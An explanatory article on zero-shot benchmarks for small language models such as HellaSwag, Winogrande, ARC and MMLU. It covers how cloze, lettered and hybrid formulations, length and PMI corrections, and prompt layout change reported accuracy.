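# Zero-shot benchmarks for small language models: what HellaSwag, Winogrande, TriviaQA and similar tests measure, and where they mislead

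## What are these tests, and why are small models scored on them?

Zero-shot benchmarks are sets of short questions that researchers give a language model without first showing it any solved examples. The score, called accuracy, is the percentage of questions the model gets right. Papers on small models, meaning those with up to a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), repeatedly use the same dozen or so tests: HellaSwag, Winogrande, PIQA, ARC, OpenBookQA, BoolQ, SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA, often with TriviaQA, LAMBADA and MMLU. These tests are standard only by custom, and most of their creators designed them for a rather different kind of system.

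Most of the small models scored on these tests are base models, which have only been trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers of chat assistants train a base model further on instructions and conversations. Without that further training, a model given a question may answer it or may continue with three more questions, since text on the web also includes lists of questions.

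The "shot" terminology comes largely from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction in plain words but no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt contains as many solved examples as fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stay fixed in both conditions, so it can use the examples only as text in the prompt. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that zero-shot testing is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know what form the answer should take.

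For small models, though, examples can hurt as well as help. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that examples tended to help larger models more. On LAMBADA, a fill-in-the-blank prompt with several examples raised the largest model's accuracy by 10% and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20%.

### The standard battery

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, reports results on ten of the tests for models of many sizes. The last column below gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the three models with about a billion parameters: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B. Each prompt included five solved examples and used the cloze formulation, in which a program scores each answer text separately as a continuation of the question. The item counts also come from *OLMES*, which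 leaves out LAMBADA and TriviaQA because it covers only tests with answer options.

| Test | Year | Task | Options | Items | Chance level | Three 1B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2019 | Pick the ending of a short scene or how-to text | 4 | 10,042 | 25% | 48.0–65.2% |
| Winogrande | 2020 | Fill a gap with one of two nouns | 2 | 1,267 | 50% | 52.7–60.1% |
| PIQA | 2020 | Pick the way to reach a practical goal | 2 | 1,838 | 50% | 68.9–74.1% |
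| ARC-Easy | 2018 | School science questions | 4 | 2,376 | 25% | 63.4–69.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 2018 | Harder school science questions | 4 | 1,172 | 25% | 31.4–38.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 2018 | Elementary science questions | 4 | 500 | 25% | 40.4–47.6% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | Yes/no question about a passage | 2 | 3,270 | 50% | 51.3–63.6% |
| SocialIQA | 2019 | How people feel or act in a situation | 3 | 1,954 | 33% | 46.4–51.5% |
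| CommonsenseQA | 2019 | Everyday knowledge | 5 | 1,221 | 20% | 50.9–62.2% |
| MMLU | 2021 | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4 | 14,042 | 25% | 31.1–33.6% |
| LAMBADA | 2016 | Give the last word of a passage | none | – | near 0 | – |
| TriviaQA | 2017 | Write the answer to a trivia question | none | – | near 0 | – |

One ARC-Easy question is "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the answer is iron. Each PIQA item has a goal, such as "how do you stab something?", and two methods. In this example, the correct method is to stick a sharp object through the thing, and the wrong one is to pin it with a sharp object. In a Winogrande item, the model has to fill the gap in "John moved the couch from the garage to the backyard to create space ..." with either "garage" or "backyard". The answer is "garage", because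 John was making room there.

Unlike most of these tests, TriviaQA offers no answer options, so the model writes its answer as free text, and a program checks that text against the accepted answers. LAMBADA also has no options, but the model only has to produce one word.

Chance level is the accuracy that random guessing would give, and a score means little without it. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses randomly at the rest. With chance level *c*, its accuracy is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives *k* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). OLMo-1B scored 65.2% on HellaSwag, which has four options per question, and 59.3% on Winogrande, which has two. By this formula, those scores correspond to knowing about 54% and 19% of the answers. Real models don't divide questions so cleanly into known and unknown, because some wrong options (distractors) are more tempting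 than others. Even so, a point of accuracy on a two-option test isn't equivalent to a point on a four-option test.

### Why small models get these tests

Harder and more practical tests exist, but small base models mostly fail them. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.61-billion-parameter model from the company Gensyn, built so that outsiders can recompute any step of its training bit for bit. It scored 1.5% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size trained on ten times as much text, scored 3.3%. With scores this low, it is hard to tell whether one training recipe is better than another. Gu and colleagues say more generally that tasks requiring written answers, mathematics or code tend to give a less useful signal early in training and for smaller base models.

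Small models' scores on the standard battery are more informative. All three of the billion-parameter models are well clear of chance on most of the ten tests with scores in the table. However, Pythia-1B's 52.7% on Winogrande is barely above the 50% expected from guessing, OLMo-1B does little better on BoolQ, and none of the three is well clear of chance on MMLU. The tests vary more in how well they separate the models. OLMo-1B leads Pythia-1B, the lowest scorer, by 17 points on HellaSwag, but OLMo-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B are within 1.2 points of each other on six of the ten tests. The results also depend heavily on the cloze formulation. When Gu and colleagues instead listed the options with letters and scored the models on the letter, the same three models got between 24.0% and 25.4% on ARC-Easy, about what guessing gives.

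Cloze scoring also suits base models because the model doesn't have to follow an instruction or even produce a reply. A researcher simply reads off the probability it gives to each answer text. TriviaQA depends more on how the model replies, so a model that rambles can lose credit for a fact it has learned.

The tests also take far less computing than training does. Gu and colleagues estimate that their evaluations, which included models of up to 70 billion parameters, took around 400 hours on a single graphics processor. Training Open-1B took 48 much faster processors nearly 28 days, or some 32,000 processor-hours. A team can therefore run the tests repeatedly during training.

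The last reason is habit, which is reasonable here because a new score is of little use without older scores to compare it with. The GPT-3 paper alone reported results for eight model sizes, starting at 125 million parameters, and later papers added their own. Anyone who trains a small model today can therefore compare it with published results, but the scores are comparable only where the test set-ups match, and often they do not.

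### How tests for one kind of model became tests for another

Most of these tests date from 2017 to 2020, when the usual approach was fine-tuning, which meant training a language model further on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of labelled examples written for the task. Many of the datasets therefore came with a large training set as well as the questions held back for testing. Brown and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can exploit patterns peculiar to that dataset, so its score may exaggerate its ability at the underlying task.

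*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported zero-shot results for GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, on a range of existing tests. Some of the results were weak. Brown and colleagues point out that GPT-2 scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

GPT-3's results made zero-shot testing respectable. The model scored 76.2% on LAMBADA, where the previous best was 68.0%, and 64.3% on TriviaQA, where the best fine-tuned model that also answered without looking anything up scored 60.5%. On HellaSwag it scored 78.9%, below the fine-tuned record of 85.6%. After this it was reasonable to treat a score obtained with no task-specific training as a measurement of the base model itself, and perhaps a fairer one, since the model had no training set from which to learn a test's quirks.

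Software then made the method routine. EleutherAI, a research group that trains and studies open models, released the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that formats the tests, runs them on a model and computes the scores. It is still used. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, cites both the harness and OLMES.

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, opened its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that included ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, Winogrande and MMLU. Hugging Face counts more than 11,000 models evaluated since then, and *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, put the audience at two million visitors in a year. The leaderboard was not zero-shot. It gave models 25 solved examples for ARC-Challenge, 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for Winogrande, according to Gu and colleagues. Because people call these tests "zero-shot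 benchmarks" even when models are given examples, it is worth checking how many a given paper used.

By June 2024 Hugging Face had concluded that scores were "plateauing" and moved the leaderboard to harder tests. It has since archived the project.

### Who still uses them, and for what

Model developers still report scores on these older tests. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2026), a critical study of HellaSwag, lists GPT-4, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose reports include it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its largest base model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scores 88.0% on HellaSwag and 81.5% on Winogrande, both zero-shot, and 85.6% on TriviaQA with five examples. But HellaSwag does little to distinguish models at that scale. The three DeepSeek base models in that comparison differ more than fivefold in total parameters, yet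 their HellaSwag scores are within 2.3 points of one another. Their scores on SimpleQA Verified, a harder factual test, range from 28.3% to 55.2%.

Donaghy and colleagues followed the OLMES rules to test Open-1B, a model with a billion parameters. They reported 48.6% on HellaSwag, 54.1% on Winogrande and 30.0% on TriviaQA, against 67.5%, 67.8% and 50.1% for OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which need less computing power but are less precise than the usual format. It was also trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the 8-bit arithmetic.

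Researchers use such scores to make four kinds of decision, one of which is the choice of training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI chose the proportions of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its researchers trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens drawn from a different mixture of sources. They evaluated each small model on a suite of tasks and, for each task, fitted a statistical model that predicts the result from the mixture. Then they searched for the mixture with the best predicted average across the tasks.

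Very small models often score no better than chance on accuracy, so the team used bits per byte instead, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model (lower is better). They also removed BoolQ from their suite after finding that models usually switch between its more common and less common answers.

Architecture is another such decision. Developers usually train two small models that differ in one component, run the tests on both and keep the component with the better scores. Comparisons in reports on finished models are less controlled. *DeepSeek-V4* compares a new model with 13 billion active parameters (those in use for any one token) to an older one with 37 billion, and credits the new model's overall advantage to changes in architecture, data and training together. That advantage is hard to see on the old tests, where the new model scores 0.7 points lower on HellaSwag,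 0.5 lower on TriviaQA and 0.6 higher on Winogrande.

Engineers also use the scores to check compressed models. To make a model smaller and faster, they store its parameters with fewer bits or delete some of them, then run the tests on both versions. If the accuracies are nearly equal, they report that compression did little harm.

Safety researchers apply the same reasoning to interventions meant to make a model less dangerous, such as filtering hazardous documents out of its training data or removing specific knowledge after training. They usually cite unchanged scores on the battery as evidence that the intervention did not reduce general capability. Here, as with compression, the researcher hopes to find no difference, which makes it more important that the test can detect a loss if there is one. Open-1B scored 25.9% on MMLU with lettered options. An intervention that erased everything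 such a model knew about all 57 subjects would lower that score by only about one point, to the 25% expected from guessing.

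## How does a model that only predicts text answer a multiple-choice question?

A program, rather than the model, selects the answer. It places each option in turn after the question, scores that text by the probability the model assigns to it, and takes the highest-scoring option as the model's answer.

Take an invented question in the style of ARC: "Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar?" The options are oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how EleutherAI's evaluation harness scores a question like this:

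1. The program builds a prompt from the question, usually ending in "Answer:".
2. It appends one option, splits the whole text into tokens and runs the model once. A language model predicts the next token at every position in parallel, so a single run gives the probability of each token in the option, given everything before it.
3. It takes the logarithm of each of those probabilities and adds them up. The sum is the option's log-likelihood.
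4. It does the same for the other options.
5. It corrects the log-likelihoods for length or commonness, if the test calls for that, and takes the highest.

For a prompt *q* and an option *a* consisting of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, the log-likelihood is

ln P(*a* | *q*) = ln P(*t*₁ | *q*) + ln P(*t*₂ | *q*, *t*₁) + … + ln P(*t*ₘ | *q*, *t*₁ … *t*ₘ₋₁)

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.12, for a log-likelihood of −2.12. It gives "carbon" a probability of 0.10, and "dioxide" 0.90 after "carbon", so "carbon dioxide" has a probability of 0.09 and a log-likelihood of −2.41. The program selects "oxygen" because its log-likelihood is higher, and marks the question wrong. The accuracy score doesn't reflect how close the two options were.

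Scoring four options normally takes four runs of the model. An option that is one token long needs no run of its own, because the run for any other option already gives the probability of every possible token after the prompt. Most models treat a word and the space before it as one token, so a prompt that ends in a space splits the text in a way that rarely appeared in training. The harness avoids this by moving the space to the start of the option.

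### Three ways to present the question

The steps above work for any text, so researchers can choose what goes into the prompt and what the program scores. The table shows each prompt on one line to save space, but real prompts start a new line for each option.

| Formulation | Prompt | What the program scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | Question: Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar? Answer: | "oxygen", "carbon dioxide", "nitrogen", "helium" |
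| Multiple-choice | Question: Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar? A. oxygen B. carbon dioxide C. nitrogen D. helium Answer: | "A", "B", "C", "D" |
| Hybrid | Question: Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar? – oxygen – carbon dioxide – nitrogen – helium Answer: | "oxygen", "carbon dioxide", "nitrogen", "helium" |

The multiple-choice formulation needs only one run of the model, and length can't distort the result because every letter is a single token. But the model has to connect each letter with the text beside it, a skill that Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. They showed the largest GPT-3 model a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, and it favoured "A", which meant pizza. When they reversed the order, it still favoured "A", which now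 meant French beans.

One study measured symbol binding, the ability to link each answer option to its letter, by giving several models 100 OpenBookQA questions with the four options in every possible order. It then calculated how often each model chose its most frequent answer to each question. A model that always picks the same letter scores 25%, and GPT-2 scored close to that. Small base models mostly lack symbol binding, so researchers usually score them with the cloze formulation, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer.

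The hybrid formulation shows the options but doesn't require the model to answer with a letter. As Gu and colleagues point out, it also mostly removes the effect of answer length. Once the first token or two have settled which listed option is coming, the remaining tokens have probabilities close to one and hardly change the summed log-probability. Gu and colleagues left this formulation out of their standard because few others use it.

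### Correcting for length and commonness

In the cloze formulation, raw log-likelihood favors short options, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. It also favors common phrases. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a question asking which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*. The right line may score badly only because it is unusual English.

Gu and colleagues compare four ways of scoring an option *a* after a prompt *q*:

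- **None:** ln P(*a* | *q*)
- **Token:** ln P(*a* | *q*) ÷ number of tokens in *a*
- **Character:** ln P(*a* | *q*) ÷ number of characters in *a*
- **PMI:** ln P(*a* | *q*) − ln P(*a* | "Answer:")

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. The second term, called the prior, is the log-likelihood of the same answer after "Answer:" without the question. The difference measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. Computing the prior requires extra runs of the model, while the other three corrections reuse numbers the program already has.

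These corrections can disagree completely. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Option | Characters | Tokens | Log-likelihood | Prior | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | **−4** | −5 | −4.0 | −1.0 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 5 | −10 | −12 | **−2.0** | **−0.5** | 2 |
| C | 10 | 3 | −8 | −14 | −2.7 | −0.8 | **6** |

Raw scoring picks A, which is short. Both length corrections pick B, which is long but has fairly predictable words. PMI picks C because the question makes C about 400 times (e⁶) more probable, but makes A less than three times more probable. The model's probabilities are the same in every case, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which scoring method produced it.

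For most tests, the harness reports both "acc", which uses the raw log-likelihood, and "acc_norm", which divides it by length in bytes (the same as characters in plain English text). EleutherAI's note *multiple choice normalization* explains why the harness doesn't divide by the number of tokens. If it did, two models that gave every text the same probability could get different scores because they split the text into different tokens. Gu and colleagues consider this irrelevant because the correction only ranks the options for one model at a time. That is true of a single question, but people mostly use accuracies to compare models, and EleutherAI's objection holds for those comparisons.

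Dividing by the number of characters can introduce its own bias. BoolQ's answers are "yes" and "no", and "yes" is one letter longer. Log-likelihoods are negative, so dividing by a larger number brings them closer to zero and gives "yes" a small advantage. In the results from Gu and colleagues, this correction raises Pythia-1B's BoolQ score from 56.6% to 61.1%. The gain doesn't come from understanding the passages better, and they use the raw log-likelihood for that test.

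### When several wordings share one meaning

A model also spreads its probability over wordings that the test doesn't offer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), which takes its title from this effect, illustrates it with a CommonsenseQA question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath"; the others are "Coffee cup", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may well give a high probability to "Bathtub", which isn't an option, leaving less for the rarer "Whirlpool bath". "Puddle" can then score higher even though the model gives more probability to the right idea. In the question about plants, "CO2" would compete with "carbon dioxide" in the same way. If "CO2" had a probability of 0.20, the two wordings together would have 0.29, more than twice as much as oxygen, but the program would still mark the model's answer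 wrong.

PMI partly compensates for this, because "Whirlpool bath" is improbable after almost any question and so has a very low prior. Holtzman and colleagues compute the prior after a short phrase typical of the test, such as "the answer is:". They tried PMI on 16 sets of questions with eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, and it gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. On OpenBookQA, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 17.2% (below chance) with raw log-likelihoods and 42.8% with PMI.

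They also tried to remove the competition altogether, using COPA, a test of cause and effect. One item asks whether the bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". In the flipped version, each option comes first and the program scores the same ending, "the bar closed". Rewording the correct option as "it was 3:30AM" lowered its log-likelihood from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but made almost no difference in the flipped one.

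Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw scoring does worse than PMI, but their accuracy results only partly support this. Flipping the items raised raw accuracy for four of the eight models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it slightly for three. But the flipped sentences read less naturally, which may have hidden some of the gain.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that competition can change an answer only if the gap between the top two options is no larger than the probability left for all other texts. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, a gap of 0.20, which leaves 0.10 for all other texts. Even if that 0.10 consisted entirely of synonyms for "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would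 still win. With the cloze formulation, other texts usually have almost all the probability, so this test rarely rules competition out.

Listing the options in the prompt moves most of the probability onto them. This should raise accuracy if surface form competition is the main problem, but accuracy fell for two of the three base models in the study. PMI improved accuracy on all three tests whenever the prompt left the options out, so it seems to be a useful correction for base models even if surface form competition is not the whole reason. Its drawback is that it lowers the score of answers that are right for many different questions, because those answers have a high prior.

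The way researchers score Winogrande avoids these problems. In the sentence about John's couch, the program fills the gap first with "garage" and then with "backyard", each time scoring only the words after the gap, "is small". It picks the noun that makes those words more probable. The scored text is identical for both options, so its length and rarity don't differ between them, and all four corrections give the same answer.

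The method goes back to *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018), which applied it to the Winograd Schema Challenge, an earlier set of 273 sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. When the program scored the whole sentence, most errors occurred because the probability of the noun inserted in place of the pronoun outweighed the probabilities of the other words. Leaving that noun out of the sum corrected more than 60% of the wrong answers and gave higher accuracy with every model in the comparison.

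### Which correction suits which test

Gu and colleagues tested all four corrections on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, again with five solved examples. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent, with the correction that OLMES prescribes in bold. It omits Winogrande, where the choice of correction makes no difference.

| Test | None | Token | Character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
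| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | **74.5** | 61.2 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | **77.6** | 64.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 76.5 | **78.7** | 70.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | **49.0** |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | **54.1** |
| BoolQ | **77.4** | 77.4 | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA | 51.5 | 56.2 | **57.4** | 53.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | **68.4** |
| MMLU | 39.5 | 41.9 | **42.2** | 42.2 |

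No correction is best on every benchmark. PMI worked best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, and character normalisation worked best for all 15 on HellaSwag. Gu and colleagues attribute the OpenBookQA result to unexpected words and phrases in the options. For HellaSwag, Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the wrong endings are often strange regardless of what comes before them. PMI subtracts that strangeness, and so removes much of the evidence that an ending is wrong.

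The choice of correction can double a small model's score. Pythia-1B's accuracy on OpenBookQA is 20.2% with no correction and 40.4% with PMI. PMI was best or joint best for all three of the billion-parameter models on ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU. For Llama 3 8B, character normalisation did better than PMI on three of those four benchmarks, so the correction that works best for small models may not be quite the best for larger ones.

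Choosing a correction beforehand is more honest than trying every one and reporting the best score, and it lowers scores only slightly. On average, the corrections that OLMES prescribes score 1.1 points below the best one for each model on BoolQ, and at most 0.6 points below it on every other test.

The correction that gives the highest accuracy is not necessarily the most informative. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) judged corrections by how well their scores track training, using checkpoints from 2-billion-parameter models that were each trained on a single European language. PMI won 66% of its comparisons with other corrections on lifting scores clearly above chance, but only 18% on whether scores rose steadily during training. Character normalisation did best overall by a narrow margin, winning 55% of its comparisons. None of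 the languages was English, and the Spanish tests offered PMI for only a few tasks, so the results are more a reason to be cautious about using PMI during training than a reason to drop it.

### Rescaling for chance

The formula (score − chance)/(1 − chance), which estimates the share of questions a model answers without guessing, also lets researchers put tests with different numbers of options on one scale. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. An accuracy of 62% becomes 0.49 with four options but 0.24 with two.

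Rescaling can change which model has the better average. Suppose one model scores 70% on a four-option test and 50% on a two-option test, and another scores 50% and 70% on the same tests. Both average 60%. After rescaling, the first averages 0.30 and the second 0.37, because a point above chance counts for more on the two-option test. But random error grows by the same factor, so rescaling doesn't make it easier to tell two models apart on a given test.

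A model can also score below chance. Pythia-1B's uncorrected 20.2% on OpenBookQA rescales to −0.06. A score like that means the method systematically favours wrong options, for instance because they are shorter or more common. Qian and colleagues set negative values to zero, which stops them from lowering an average but also hides this kind of fault.

### What cloze scoring cannot do

With the cloze formulation, the model never sees the other options, so it can't assess an answer that depends on them. The clearest case is "None of the above", which the program scores as a bare phrase after the question, even though whether it is right depends on the other options. "All of the above" has the same problem, as does a question such as "Which of these animals is the heaviest?", where the right answer may be a dog if the alternatives are a cat and a mouse. Correcting the scores for an answer's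 length or commonness doesn't fix this, because the model still doesn't see the alternatives.

Cloze scoring can also fail when several options are partly right and the task is to find the best. The model scores each option separately, and the program compares only the final scores, not the options themselves. This is one reason strong models usually do better on exam-style tests when the prompt lists the options with letters.

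The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities. Biderman and colleagues note that many companies don't release these for models they offer only as an online service. For those models, researchers have to ask for a written reply and extract the answer from it.

Some newer tests allow for both kinds of model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, uses cloze scoring for base models and written replies for instruction-trained models. In the part that native speakers wrote for their own languages, each item has two solutions. Where a language would still have enough items, this part excludes those whose solutions differ in length by more than 25 bytes, so the choice of length correction should matter less there.

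## How much does the format change the score?

A model's score on the same test can vary widely depending on who ran the test. In 2024, Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge scores from Hugging Face's leaderboard, the developers' papers on Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Falcon and OLMo, and the model card (a short technical summary) for Llama 3. The table compares some of these scores with the OLMES scores. The models are old, but they illustrate the problem well because so many teams tested them.

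| Source | Solved examples | Formulation | Correction | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | Cloze (uncertain) | Unclear | 43.2 | 48.8 | – |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | Cloze | Character | 45.9 | 49.4 | – |
| Falcon paper | 0 | Cloze | Character (uncertain) | 45.9 | 49.4 | – |
| OLMo paper | 0 | Cloze | PMI | 48.5 | – | – |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | Character | 53.1 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
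| Llama 3 model card | 25 | Multiple-choice | None | 53.7 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| OLMES | 5 | Better of the two | PMI for cloze | 54.2 | 67.3 | 79.3 |

Llama 2 7B's scores range from 43.2% to 54.2%. Some of that difference probably comes from the number of solved examples in the prompt. The Llama 2 paper and the leaderboard both used cloze scoring with the same length correction, but the leaderboard gave the model 25 examples instead of none, and the leaderboard score is seven points higher.

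For Llama 3 8B, the formulation matters more. With 25 examples, the model scored 60.2% in cloze and 78.6% with lettered options, and developers have published both results as "25-shot ARC-Challenge". The formulation also changes the gap between models. Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 13B by 0.8 points on the leaderboard, which uses cloze, and by 11 points on the model card, which uses lettered options.

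### Learning to answer with a letter

To do well with lettered options, a model has to identify the right answer and match it to its letter (symbol binding). Eight of the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested apparently couldn't do the matching. On ARC-Challenge, they scored 24.1–28.1% with letters, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but 31.4–49.7% in the cloze format.

Models learn to answer with letters during training. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU and found that its letter score stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score was already giving a useful signal. The letter score then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. The finished model scored 54.4% with letters and 42.4% with cloze. Because letter scores can miss early progress, *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*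 (2025) used cloze even for MMLU, which most developers run with letters.

Further training can also teach the format without adding much relevant knowledge. Robinson and colleagues compared GPT-3 with Codex, a version that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. On OpenBookQA with five examples, GPT-3 scored 57.4% with its best cloze method and 41.4% with letters, while Codex scored 65.6% with cloze and 83.0% with letters. The letter score doubled, and code seems unlikely to have taught the model that much elementary science. Code contains many lists and labels that refer to other items, which may have helped the model learn symbol binding.

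A model's size is a poor guide to whether it can answer with letters. Falcon-7B scored 27.2% on ARC-Challenge with letters, while StableLM2-1.6B scored 50.6% and Qwen2-0.5B scored 48.4%. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, suggests that the amount of training text matters. It compares small models' MMLU letter scores before and after instruction training. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B improved markedly, but models that had already trained on more than 10 trillion tokens improved little or not at all, apparently because they had already learned the format. A small model with a weak letter score may therefore lack the knowledge, or it may just not have trained on enough text to learn the format.

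A format failure can look like a loss of knowledge. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes Cloe, a compressed model whose parameters can take only three values. Cloe scored 22.97% on MMLU, which at first suggested that compression had destroyed its knowledge. The developers then found that it had answered "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions. The score was therefore almost no evidence of what the model knew, and they switched to scoring the answer texts. Counting how often a model picks each letter takes a few seconds and would expose many such cases.

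For strong models, cloze is the misleading format. Llama 3 70B scored 69.0% on ARC-Challenge in cloze format and 93.7% when it chose among lettered options. On MMLU, it scored 60.7% and 79.8%, respectively. Part of the reason is that the model never sees the other options in cloze format.

### Some tests suit letters and others suit cloze

Even among models that can answer by letter, the better formulation depends on the test. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without solved examples. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent.

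| Test | Cloze | Letters | Letters minus cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.5 | 77.8 | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.7 | 69.4 | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.9 | 73.5 | +29.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 62.6 | 89.1 | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 40.1 | 63.6 | +23.5 |
| Winogrande | 65.6 | 58.1 | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 78.0 | 60.3 | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 70.8 | 34.4 | −36.4 |

Models scored higher with letters on tests that resemble school exams, and higher with cloze on tests where they continue or complete a text. This makes sense because they were trained to continue text. Solved examples reduced the differences, mainly by raising scores in the lower-scoring formulation, but even ten examples usually didn't eliminate the differences.

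The differences on the exam-style tests are large partly because of how Lee and colleagues ran cloze. On every test, they divided log-likelihoods by the number of tokens, and the MMLU prompt they show has nothing between the question and the answer text. Their 22 models averaged 39.7% on CommonsenseQA in cloze, while Pythia-1B scored 50.9% under the OLMES rules, with PMI and five examples.

Lee and colleagues also tried choosing the formulation separately for each question. They trained a small classifier to predict which one a given model would handle better, and reported large gains over using the better formulation for the whole test. For Qwen3 0.6B, accuracy on Winogrande rose from 52.9% to 81.2%.

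These gains are hard to interpret because the paper lists the index of the answer among the classifier's inputs. Suppose a model always picks "A" on a two-option test and is therefore right about half the time. A classifier given the position of the correct answer can choose letters for the questions where A is correct and cloze for the rest. If cloze accuracy is 53%, the combined score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.53, or about 76%, although the model has shown no extra ability. When Lee and colleagues instead trained the classifier on human judgements of which formulation suited each question, average scores fell on eight of nine tests. Those judgements depend on a question's wording and not on the position of its answer, so we would expect this drop if the gains came mostly from the index.

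### Option order and prompt wording

A model that can answer by letter may still favour some letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. With the answer always at A, it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been 14 points ahead in the original order.

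Zheng and colleagues then asked whether models favour certain letters or certain places in the list. When they shuffled the letters, so that "B" might come first, GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias hardly changed. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, most of the bias disappeared. For many models, then, the letter matters more than the place, although some of the 20 models kept a clear preference for certain places. Cloze scoring doesn't have this problem. For lettered options, one remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities, but with four options this takes at least four times as much computing. Zheng and colleagues propose a method that needs less computing. It estimates the bias from a small share of the questions and removes it from the rest.

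Prompt wording and layout can matter too. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested ten random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, changing only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a word like "Passage". The median gap between a model's best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and in the most extreme case LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points.

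A layout that helped one model often didn't help another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different layout. Using the same layout for every model therefore makes results repeatable, but it may still favor some models over others.

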